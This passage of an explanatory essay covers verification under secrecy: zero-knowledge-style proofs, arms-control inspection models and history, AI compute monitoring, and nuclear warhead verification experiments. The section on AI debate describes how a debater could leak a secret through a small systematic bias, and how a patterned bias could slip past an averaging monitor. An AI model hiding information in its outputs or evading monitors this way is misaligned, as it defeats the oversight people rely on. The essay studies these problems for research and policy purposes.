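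This asks less of the signer than Carnegie and Carson ask of an intermediary organisation, because the signer only answers narrow questions and does not have to weigh the evidence or reach the verdict. But if the signer colludes with the company and signs a false result, the resulting proof looks exactly like a good one, and the partner never sees the questions and answers that might have made it suspicious.

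### Accurate arguments that leak

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debate can reach the right verdict through accurate statements and still disclose a secret. Suppose many true arguments would establish that a bridge is unsafe. A debater can also lead the judge to believe that the owner neglected maintenance by choosing the arguments that suggest it. The sensor in Simmons's missile silo could similarly hide an address in its choice among valid signatures.

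Holland and colleagues measure the effect in a mathematical model of debate. At each step of a long computation, one debater reports the probability that the next bit is a 1. The two sides then draw the bit with that probability, unless the opponent challenges the report as inaccurate. If the first debater knows a secret yes-or-no fact, it can add an amount Δ to every report when the answer is yes and subtract Δ when the answer is no. If Δ is small enough, an honest opponent will almost never have grounds for a challenge, and the verdict hardly changes. But the information disclosed grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until much of the secret has been revealed.

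For example, a coin might land heads 51 per cent of the time if the secret is yes and 49 per cent if it is no. Someone who guesses the secret from the majority result will be right about 58 per cent of the time after 100 tosses and about 98 per cent of the time after 10,000.

The numbers in the debate model are less alarming. The result guarantees a nearly unchanged verdict only when Δ is below 1/2,400 or an even smaller bound, so matching the exposure from 10,000 coin tosses would take nearly six million steps. The model also describes idealised machines, and Holland and colleagues did not test language models. A debater that argues in words might leak information faster, because choosing an argument gives it far more freedom than adjusting a decimal.

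An answer can reveal extra information even when no one intends it to. One example from the research is a search program that may return any correct item. Suppose a regulator asks an office for one faulty record, and three of the four faulty records come from the same branch. A program that picks a faulty record at random always gives a correct answer, but three times in four the record comes from that branch, which suggests where most of the faults are.

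To limit deliberate leaks, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent reports. Averaging over 10,000 reports can reveal a steady bias about 100 times smaller than checking a single report can. An unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least three times in five, while one with a detectable bias wins at most once in 150. The judge must do more work, and the test catches only persistent bias in one direction. A debater could still leak information by raising and lowering its reports in a pattern that the reader knows, because the average error would stay near zero.

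Zero knowledge would not prevent this kind of leak either. Goldreich and colleagues define it as a property of a prover that follows its prescribed program, and it protects that prover from a prying verifier. If an AI system holds a company's secrets and departs from the protocol, zero knowledge does not protect the company.

### Proving that a document search was complete

Lawyers have a similar problem when a defendant must hand over every relevant document. The plaintiff wants to be sure the defendant held nothing back, but the irrelevant documents may contain secrets. Here one can calculate how many irrelevant documents the plaintiff has to see.

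Suppose software gives every document a score, and all the relevant documents score higher than all the irrelevant ones. The plaintiff then needs to see only the highest-scoring document that the defendant called irrelevant. If that document is irrelevant, so is every document with a lower score.

*Verifying Classification with Limited Disclosure* (Bhandari and Shan, 2025) extends this idea to more complicated rules for separating relevant from irrelevant documents. The defendant gives all its documents and labels to a trusted third party, such as a court or a cloud provider. The third party treats every document labelled irrelevant as a suspect and checks them one at a time. It drops a suspect if no permitted rule could make that document relevant while keeping the defendant's relevant documents relevant and the other remaining suspects irrelevant. The plaintiff receives the relevant documents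 and the remaining suspects. A court settles any disagreement about a label, and if the defendant was wrong, the plaintiff gets every document, so the defendant is worse off hiding a relevant document than disclosing it.

The number of irrelevant documents shown is at most the *leave-one-out dimension* of the permitted rules, which is the size of the largest group of documents in which any document could be the only relevant one. The plaintiff has to look at each document in such a group to rule out that it is the one the defendant hid. In the worst case, any method that guarantees finding every relevant document must show at least that many irrelevant documents minus one. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, had already proved for simpler rules that every correct method must reveal certain critical documents, but in some cases those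 could be the whole archive.

Bhandari and Shan find a much better limit when the two kinds of document are far apart. Software often represents a document as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, and a flat boundary through the origin separates the relevant arrows from the others. The *margin*, γ, measures how far the arrows stay from the boundary. A margin of 0.5 means that every arrow makes an angle of at least 30 degrees with it. If γ is more than 1/3, or about 19.5 degrees, the number of irrelevant documents shown is at most

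(2 + 2γ) / (3γ − 1)

That gives 6 documents at a margin of 0.5, 14 at 0.4 and 54 at 0.35, regardless of the archive's size. At a margin of exactly 1/3, the number can grow in proportion to d, and below 1/3 it can grow exponentially with d.

A random sample would have to cover almost the whole archive to find a single hidden document reliably. The document method can do so with certainty by showing only six documents, because it assumes a clear boundary exists. Bhandari and Shan acknowledge that real archives often lack one. If up to five documents fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, the limit on documents shown at a margin of 0.5 rises from 6 to 36, and the search may miss up to five relevant documents. They also offer a gentler version for defendants who make honest mistakes. The defendant corrects each wrong label and the check runs again, each time showing a limited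 number of further documents instead of the whole archive.

The third party still sees everything the defendant hands over. Neither it nor the plaintiff will see a document that the defendant shredded.

### The claim, the inputs and the repair

A proof's usefulness depends on the claim it proves. Proof that no SS-20 had left through the gate at Votkinsk would not have helped the American inspectors detect a second factory. Zero-knowledge proofs also still reveal their verdicts, which add up just as short reports do. A verifier that could choose any claim could eventually work out how the whole machine works, even if each proof revealed nothing beyond its verdict. The two sides therefore have to agree on which claims the verifier may test, and how many.

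A proof also cannot show that its inputs are genuine. A company could prove that a dataset contains no banned material and then train its model on a different one. Signatures help, but they only establish what the signer stated, not whether it is true. *Provable Compliance* (2026) describes signed records of compliance decisions that let an outsider confirm who issued a decision, which version of a policy it was made under, and that nobody has altered it. If the decision rests on restricted government data or a commercial screening service, the outsider can check the record but not the fact behind it. A laboratory can sign the result for the sample it received, but it cannot know whether the company will sell the same molecule.

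A failed proof also does little to show what needs fixing. By definition, an interactive proof requires nothing of the prover when the claim is false, so the verifier learns only that it did not receive a convincing proof. The cause could be a violation, a software bug or a refusal to cooperate. The overseer would need about ten more verdicts on narrower claims to locate one wrong dial among 1,000. An inspected party that broke the rule by accident can find and correct the dial itself, then submit a new proof without revealing the old or new setting. If it broke the rule on purpose, the overseer has to find a way to make it comply.

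## Why states refuse inspections that would reassure others

Zero-knowledge proofs help only if the inspected party agrees to take part. Governments often refuse inspections, even ones that would show they had kept their promises and spare both sides an arms race. One obvious reason is that they have a violation to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an honest state may also refuse, because an inspection that proved its innocence would help its rival attack it.

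The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, though rivals could often negotiate the same settlement without arming and keep the money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they rarely do, because a state can usually prove that it isn't arming by letting the other side inspect. The inspectors' salaries can't be the obstacle either, since they are tiny next to the cost of weapons.

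### A bargain between two rivals

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A worries that state B will arm. The two are bargaining over disputed issues, such as a border, worth 1 unit in each period. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a future unit by a discount factor, δ, which is less than 1. A period has four steps:

1. A either takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of what is in dispute. The costly action ends the bargaining.
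2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it secretly decides whether to spend k on a weapons programme. The programme succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone learns that B has armed.
4. If the programme has not yet succeeded, A may still detect it, with probability τ. This is lower when B is closed and A relies on satellites and spies, and higher when B is open.

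In Coe and Vaynman's model, A never detects a programme that doesn't exist. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their main results but would make deals harder to keep, because A would sometimes punish an honest B.

### Deals without inspections

In a *closed deal*, B promises not to arm but admits no inspectors, and A rewards it with better terms. The deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

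The left side is what B risks losing by cheating. S is the surplus, the value that the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, and the most A can offer as a reward. B loses that reward if its programme succeeds and becomes obvious (probability λ), or if it fails and A detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)). The right side is what B stands to gain by cheating. G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. B gets this gain only if the programme succeeds, but spends k either way.

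Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, S is 1, k is 0.05 and G is 3. (These numbers are invented.) The condition becomes

0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.49

so A needs a detection probability of at least 43 per cent per period. That is well short of certainty. If B cheated anyway and kept trying, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of arming before A caught it, but the likely loss of its reward is enough to deter it from starting.

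The detection probability A needs is sensitive to the other numbers. If B's chance of success rises from 20 to 30 per cent per period, A needs a detection probability of 78 per cent. If the gain from arming falls from 3 to 2, 18 per cent is enough. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, since one secret bomb matters much more to a rival that has none.

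### When openness costs too much

If inspections revealed only whether state B was complying, states A and B could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, A would learn of a violation at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. Neither side would lose any military advantage by signing, and both would save money.

Real inspectors also learn where the radars are and which officers dislike the government. An *open deal* therefore has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that A's detection probability be high enough to deter B. The *security requirement* is that the inspections not help A so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. The second can be written as

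1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what A would get from a conflict while B was open, N is what B would get once newly armed, and V is what B would get without a deal. The right side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in the future, which is 10 units when δ is 0.9. The left side is the sum of the current period's unit, what A could get by attacking in the next period, and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the left side exceeds 10, no division of the 10 units will keep both states in the deal.

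To continue the example, suppose that a conflict without inspections would give A 7 units and B 2, and destroy 1. A newly armed B would get 5. Under the security requirement, W can rise from 7 to about 7.46. Suppose that satellites and spies alone give A a 30 per cent chance of detection, which is too low for a closed deal. Inspections can raise that chance, but each increase of 10 percentage points may shift some of the value of a conflict from B to A.

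| Value shifted to A per 10 extra points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Highest detection B can safely allow | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.1 units | 47% | 76% | Yes |
| 0.2 units | 56% | 53% | No |

The detection needed rises because A will give B less for complying if A expects to do better in a conflict. In the last row, B cannot safely allow more than 53 per cent detection, and A cannot safely accept less than 56 per cent. So B would refuse A's demand even if B had no wish to cheat, and A would be right to reject B's offer.

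How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium would require inspectors to visit only a few large plants, while a ban on making those materials into weapons could require visits to many military bases, because that work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing. They use the same reasoning to explain why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

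### Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found that Iraq had none. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

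Spies and satellites could not establish whether Iraq still had weapons programmes. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it hid most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Inspectors discovered what it had hidden only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. By 2002, American intelligence agencies were relying almost entirely on the presumption that the programmes continued. They had little direct evidence, but they didn't expect to find much in a country so good at concealment.

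Thorough inspections could have supplied the evidence. But Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that such inspections would have endangered Saddam's life. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. His Special Security Office both concealed weapons programmes and protected him, so inspectors could hardly have investigated the concealment without also learning about his security.

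Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. That pattern alone doesn't establish the motive, since a government hiding weapons would have obstructed the same visits. Captured recordings of private meetings are better evidence, because in them Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without this trade-off the two countries would have avoided the war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, established at modest cost that the country had disarmed. This answers critics who say that no inspection could have proved it. But the survey group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Proof of disarmament also might not have satisfied an American government that was already trying to remove Saddam.

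### Battleships and bare cupboards

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty but failed to limit their armies and air forces. The naval treaties signed in Washington and London had no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Britain's Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and checking the size of their guns. A navy might hide a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter.

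Armies and air forces were harder to watch because conscription could turn civilians into soldiers quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections might have solved this. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. France wanted inspections in any agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused.

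Britain wanted to hide its weakness. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared the French would discover that Britain could not honour its promise to defend them against Germany. Inspectors could therefore have done harm by causing France to lose confidence in Britain, even if they leaked nothing to Germany, whereas the danger in the model is that a rival will use what it learns to attack.

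### The same photographs for treaties and targets

A 1951 CIA report on disarmament warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union refused President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal, which would have let each side's reconnaissance aircraft fly freely over the other's territory. According to *The politics of verification*, Allan Krass's 1985 chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the flights could have calmed American fears of a surprise attack. But the United States already had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate targets, which the flights would have supplied.

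Coe and Vaynman find that the superpowers mostly signed agreements they could monitor with satellites, such as the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, in 1972. But a state that admits no inspectors still decides how much to reveal. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* reports that in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began encrypting missile telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. These measurements helped the United States estimate how much weight a Soviet missile could carry, which the SALT II treaty limited, and how accurate the missile was, which the treaty did not limit. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, but gave no clear test for when it did, and the two governments were soon arguing about violations.

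The Soviet Union dropped its objection to satellite photography in 1963, although the photographs also helped the United States choose targets. It probably did so because it wanted to use such satellites itself and because photography is hard to block. Blocking a camera in orbit requires an attack or elaborate camouflage, whereas a state can hide telemetry just by encrypting it.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed visits "anytime, anywhere" to missile-related sites. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The second round produced narrower inspections, like those at Votkinsk. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had concluded that their military objected more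 to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

Coe and Vaynman count this as a case in which the trade-off became mild enough for a deal. Part of the change came from better inspection design and the rest from politicians taking a different view of the same secrets, so it is hard to measure the trade-off separately from the politics.

### Civilian technology with military uses

In their 2023 article on dual-use technology, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They classify 24 military technologies by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and a verifier has to look more closely when it is low. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A close look at a highly integrated technology reveals more information unrelated to the inspection.

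States can often manage one of these problems. Civilian and military enrichment plants are hard to tell apart, but nuclear facilities are fairly isolated, so inspectors learn little about the rest of the economy or the army. Ships are widely used, but a battleship is easy to tell from a freighter. The prospects are worst for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons. Anti-satellite weapons joined this group in the 1970s because spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it.

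A technology can also become easier to control. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I after talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for nuclear missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Both explanations fit the model, because either change would help outsiders detect violations without inspections.

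### Evidence that would expose its source

A government that catches a rival cheating may hesitate to say so for fear of exposing its sources. Western governments hesitated for this reason to reveal evidence of war crimes in Yugoslavia. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that the same fear leads governments to withhold intelligence about nuclear violations. In the example of A and B, suppose an informant raises A's detection probability from 30 to 50 per cent, which is enough for a closed deal. If A publishes the informant's evidence and loses the informant, the probability falls back to 30 per cent, and A could be unable to enforce the next agreement.

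Carnegie and Carson's remedy is the trusted intermediary described earlier. In the nuclear case, they found that strengthening the IAEA's ability to protect intelligence led its members to share more of it, and that fewer undeclared nuclear facilities followed. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also concludes that such sharing is critical to effective verification, despite risks to both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors. The risk to inspectors can be serious when information flows from them to intelligence agencies. After the CIA used UNSCOM as cover, Iraq had good reason to suspect later inspectors.

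A government may also keep quiet about a violation to protect the agreement. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* that publicising a violation shows other states that cheating is more common than they thought and makes the cheater look more threatening. Both effects can make those states less willing to comply. Governments that understand this choose which violations to publicise, so a lack of public accusations is poor evidence that everyone is complying.

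### Three inspections or seven

In the 1963 dispute over how many suspected underground nuclear tests could be inspected, the United States and the Soviet Union started much further apart than they ended. The United States first wanted to inspect every seismic event it could not identify, then a fraction of them, then 20 a year. According to SIPRI, the Kennedy administration lowered the demand to between 10 and 20, then eight, and finally seven, with an undisclosed fallback of six. The Soviet Union moved from none to three. American negotiators insisted that the right number was a technical question, while Soviet negotiators called it a political one.

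A simple calculation shows why governments can disagree about how many inspections are enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to investigate at random. Three inspections have a 28 per cent chance of including at least one test, seven have a 55 per cent chance and 20 have a 93 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching the cheater would reject both three and seven inspections, while one that thought a 30 per cent chance would deter cheating might almost accept three.

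The Soviet Union also suggested placing unmanned seismic stations, known as "black boxes", in states that joined the ban. International scientists would visit to collect the data. Krass writes that there was good reason at the time to think such stations could greatly reduce the need for inspections, and perhaps eliminate it. The United States did not accept the proposal. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, so compromising on five inspections would not have settled the matter.

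The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the Arms Control Association, states verify the treaty solely by their own classified means. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this kind of closed deal when inspections are too hard to agree on.

### Who decides how much is enough

Krass offers a rival explanation for failures like this one. Governments that don't want an agreement can demand inspections they expect the other side to refuse. He cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in SALT I. President Nixon told Smith's team to bring up on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept this condition.

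Real technical doubts can serve the same purpose. An explosion in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, so a state might be able to hide a nuclear test that way. Daley, summarising the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, says that opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of getting caught. Gallagher (2003), in *The Politics of Verification*, follows the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, argue that in the 1980s opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainty in seismic monitoring, and that the main obstacle to a ban was that several administrations would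 not consider giving up new warhead designs that required testing.

The SIPRI chapter describes three American schools of thought about how much verification is enough. Members of the "substantive" school worry only about violations large enough to affect the military balance. Those in the "legalistic" school also care about small violations, because they show whether a state keeps its word. The motto of the "metaphysical" school came from the analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Its members assume that the other side is cheating and treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, so no inspection could satisfy them.

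American policy moved towards the third school under President Reagan, even though monitoring technology was improving. Stephen Meyer's *Verification and risk in arms control* (1984) accepts that standards will change with the political climate. It recommends comparing the threat from undetected cheating with the threat from having no limits. People easily forget this comparison when they debate only whether a treaty is verifiable.

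Krass also challenges the science adviser Jerome Wiesner's 1961 idea that deeper cuts always need closer monitoring. If Wiesner was right, demands for verification should have eased as the two arsenals grew over the next two decades, but they became stricter. Krass suggests that suspicion grows with the number of weapons, so disarmament might build enough trust to reduce the need for inspections. Coe and Vaynman's calculations do not include this effect, because in their model B's temptation to cheat does not depend on how much the two states trust each other.

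Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. If inspections were safe, each government could accept enough of them to satisfy the other side's hawks. They add that even people who want military superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

That reply works for hawks whom better evidence could persuade, but it does little for the metaphysical school or for officials who want to keep testing new warheads for their own sake. One way to tell the political explanation from the trade-off explanation is to see how a state responds when offered useful monitoring that reveals few secrets. The black boxes came close to such an offer, and the American response fits the political explanation better. Iraq fits the trade-off explanation better, because the recordings show a government worrying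 about what inspectors would learn.

### Better analysis for inspectors and spies

Daley argues that AI could make both problems worse. Software that detects a forbidden training run could also piece together a country's secrets from the harmless-looking reports described earlier. An inspected state also has to consider what a rival might learn by analysing today's records with software available ten years from now.

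He describes a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it shares, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more intrusive access and increases the original fear. A better monitoring system could therefore make agreement harder.

The argument is plausible but depends on which effect of AI is larger, and Daley doesn't measure either. In the earlier example, AI analysis that raised A's detection probability without inspections from 30 to 45 per cent would make a closed deal possible. Analysis that doubled what A learned from each inspection would move the states from the second row of the table to the third and rule out the deal. AI may also help a state conceal its work, for instance by helping it train a powerful model with less computing power than the agreed limit.

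Daley's main proposal is a design requirement he calls *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He also wants the parties to test possible evasion methods together before they negotiate, so that opponents can't easily raise a new technical objection whenever a deal is close. Government experts spent two decades doing similar work on seismic monitoring before the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a pace much too slow for AI.

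Monitoring that reveals few secrets would not help if one side did not want a deal. Daley imagines an agreement that gives the United States and China early warning of each other's large training runs, which is attractive if neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give warning. Even if both states were willing, Daley considers it conjecture that monitoring of AI chips could be filtered against a hostile government.

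## Experiments in checking nuclear warheads without learning their design

Physicists have spent three decades trying to build the kind of filtered monitoring for nuclear warheads that Daley wants for AI. Past arms treaties mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, on the assumption that limiting them also limited the warheads they carried. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. An agreement that covered warheads in storage would require inspectors to tell a real warhead from a fake without opening its container.

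### What a warhead's radiation reveals

The core of a warhead, called the *pit*, is made of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both metals come in several isotopes, varieties of the same element with different atomic weights. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a good detector outside the container can measure their proportions. The surrounding material absorbs low-energy rays more than high-energy ones, so the balance between them gives clues to what surrounds the pit. Plutonium also releases neutrons in bursts, which help show how much plutonium there is. A beam of neutrons sent through the warhead produces an image of the inside, much like an X-ray.

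A rival could use such data to model the weapon, and a country without nuclear weapons could use it to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help others acquire the bomb, so a host can't simply decide to trust the inspectors with the data.

Inspectors can check a warhead in two ways without learning its full design. An *attribute* test checks whether the object has a few agreed properties, such as more than a set mass of plutonium. A *template* test checks whether its radiation matches that of a warhead both sides already accept as genuine.

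Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that attribute tests need no secret example, but a host who knows the agreed thresholds knows exactly how to cheat. If the threshold is 2 kilograms of plutonium and the pit contains 4 (invented numbers), the host can keep half the plutonium and still pass. A template test would detect the missing plutonium and could also distinguish between types of warhead, but it relies on a more sensitive measurement.

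*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system whose templates contain only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy band. Staff at Pantex, an American weapons plant, have used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in containers. They were checking their own country's pits, though, so nobody had to hide the 16 numbers from them.

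### A box with two lights

An information barrier takes the sensitive measurement and displays only a pass or fail verdict, usually as a green or red light. The host must be sure that the box leaks nothing (*certification*), and the inspector must be sure that the light shows the true result (*authentication*). These requirements conflict, because whoever handles the box last could have altered it. The host also may not want the inspector to check the box after a test, because it may still contain secrets.

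Modern electronics make this worse. A chip can have millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, which Kowitt and colleagues note are too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2020) calls certifying and authenticating these barriers "extremely difficult".

The Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002) was the most serious attempt to apply such checks to real stockpiles. The United States, Russia and the IAEA wanted the agency to monitor weapons plutonium and uranium permanently, even while the metal's shape and composition remained classified. Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, recounts in *The Trilateral Initiative* (2008) that the parties considered four levels of ambition. The lowest would have accepted only unclassified material, and the highest would have tracked warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They chose the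 second lowest, which accepted classified material without trying to prove that it was a warhead or part of one.

According to Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, the project worked out a method only for plutonium. It came down to three questions about each sealed container:

1. Is there plutonium inside?
2. Is it weapons-grade? Shea gives the test as at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
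3. Does it weigh more than a minimum set for that site?

The equipment measured gamma rays to settle the first two questions. For the third, it counted bursts of neutrons, which come mainly from plutonium-240, and used the isotope proportions from the gamma-ray measurement to convert the count into a total plutonium mass. Opening the box disabled the equipment.

The parties also had to decide how many containers to test. They treated the loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock as a possible strategic change, which is ten containers in a stock of 1,000. By the earlier sampling calculation, inspectors would need to test 258 containers for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten bad ones. With an information barrier, they would see only a set of coloured lights for each container tested, not its contents.

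The parties never agreed on who could vouch for the equipment. If the agency supplied it, the United States and Russia would examine it by undisclosed methods, and might reject it without giving a reason or even returning it. They agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but political support ran out before they finished. The project's final report, which Shea quotes, found "no technical problem" that would prevent the agency from doing the job. That seems fair about the measurements but too optimistic about the equipment. American and Russian laboratories kept working on a prototype, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, but Mayhew notes that the agency would still have had to authenticate it. The parties also failed to agree on when monitoring could stop or on an official cost estimate.

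### An imaginary bomb in Norway

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to see whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify another's disarmament. To avoid spreading secrets, they swapped roles for an exercise in Norway in June 2009. The Norwegian hosts dismantled a mock bomb called Odin, which contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, while British inspectors followed it from room to room. The hosts took away phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read the notes before the inspectors left.

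The inspectors used a jointly built information barrier four times, and it gave the correct result each time. Before a test, they could ask the host to swap any of the barrier's modules and then examine the ones taken out. After the test, they could examine everything except the data-processing module, the one an inspector would most want to see.

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that the inspectors were highly confident that the declared objects had gone through the whole process. But the exercise could not show that the object was an Odin bomb to begin with. The two governments call this the *initialisation problem*. The exercise also had cruder weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the covers over secret tools could have hidden a container for stolen material. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts and could take measurements unsupervised.

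In December 2010 Norway and the United Kingdom held another exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with British hosts who had orders to put security first. According to their report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building and could not learn how the container was made. They left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process, and could not judge whether the seals would work or whether the host could fool the radiation detector.

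None of the missing information was about bomb design. The two governments suggest that a host could share some of these lesser secrets, such as how it protects a building, and then change its security to compensate.

In 2012, the project tested its information barrier on hundreds of grams of real plutonium per sample at Dounreay in Scotland. The team improved the analysis and tested it on standard plutonium samples in 2014. The barrier could then confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments still called it a research tool.

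The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes a Los Alamos account of a disagreement over authenticating equipment during an American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011. The inspectors did not expect to explain why they accepted or rejected a piece of equipment. The hosts wanted an equal say, because a botched check could make an honest country look guilty. The inspectors found this controlling, and their refusals made the hosts doubt the inspectors' sincerity.

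### Neutron counts that add up to the same total

An information barrier measures secret information and then has to guard it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording that information at all. The method is a template test that borrows from the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier but uses neutron measurements instead of mathematics.

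The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and the bubble stays, so each tube keeps a running total without any electronics. The two sides first agree on the number of bubbles, N_max, that a tube should collect if nothing stands between it and the neutron source. Suppose they agree on 1,200. The test then goes as follows:

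1. The host privately measures a warhead of the declared type. Suppose that enough neutrons get through to make 700 bubbles in tube A and 300 in tube B.
2. The host preloads a set of tubes with the *complement*, the number needed to reach 1,200. Tube A gets about 500 bubbles and tube B about 900. The host prepares one set for each object in the test, including the trusted example.
3. The inspector chooses the angle and the neutron energy from those the host has prepared for, and decides at random which set goes behind which object.
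4. The neutron source runs while both sides check the dose with their own instruments.
5. They count the bubbles. Behind a matching object, tube A has 500 + 700 and tube B has 900 + 300, so both read about 1,200.

The readings will vary around 1,200 because neutrons arrive at random. The typical size of this variation (the standard deviation) is the square root of the average, here about 35, so about two-thirds of readings should fall between 1,165 and 1,235.

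The scatter must not reveal the secret either. Two independent random counts averaging 500 and 700 add up to a total that varies exactly like a single random count averaging 1,200. The same is true of counts averaging 900 and 300. This works only if the preload is random too. If the host put exactly 500 bubbles in tube A every time, only the other 700 would vary. The standard deviation would be about 26 instead of 35, and after enough tests an inspector could work out the 700 from it.

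If the host has removed some of the metal, so that 800 bubbles form in tube A instead of 700, the tube's total will be about 1,300, nearly three standard deviations too high. With a longer exposure and an N_max of 5,000, the total for the same fake would be almost six standard deviations too high.

A cheating host could preload the complement of the fake instead, but it has to prepare the tubes before the inspector assigns them. The prover in the colouring puzzle likewise seals the envelopes before the verifier picks an edge. With one trusted example and one fake, the host has a 50 per cent chance in each round that both sets of tubes end up behind the right objects. Its chance of passing five rounds is 1 in 32.

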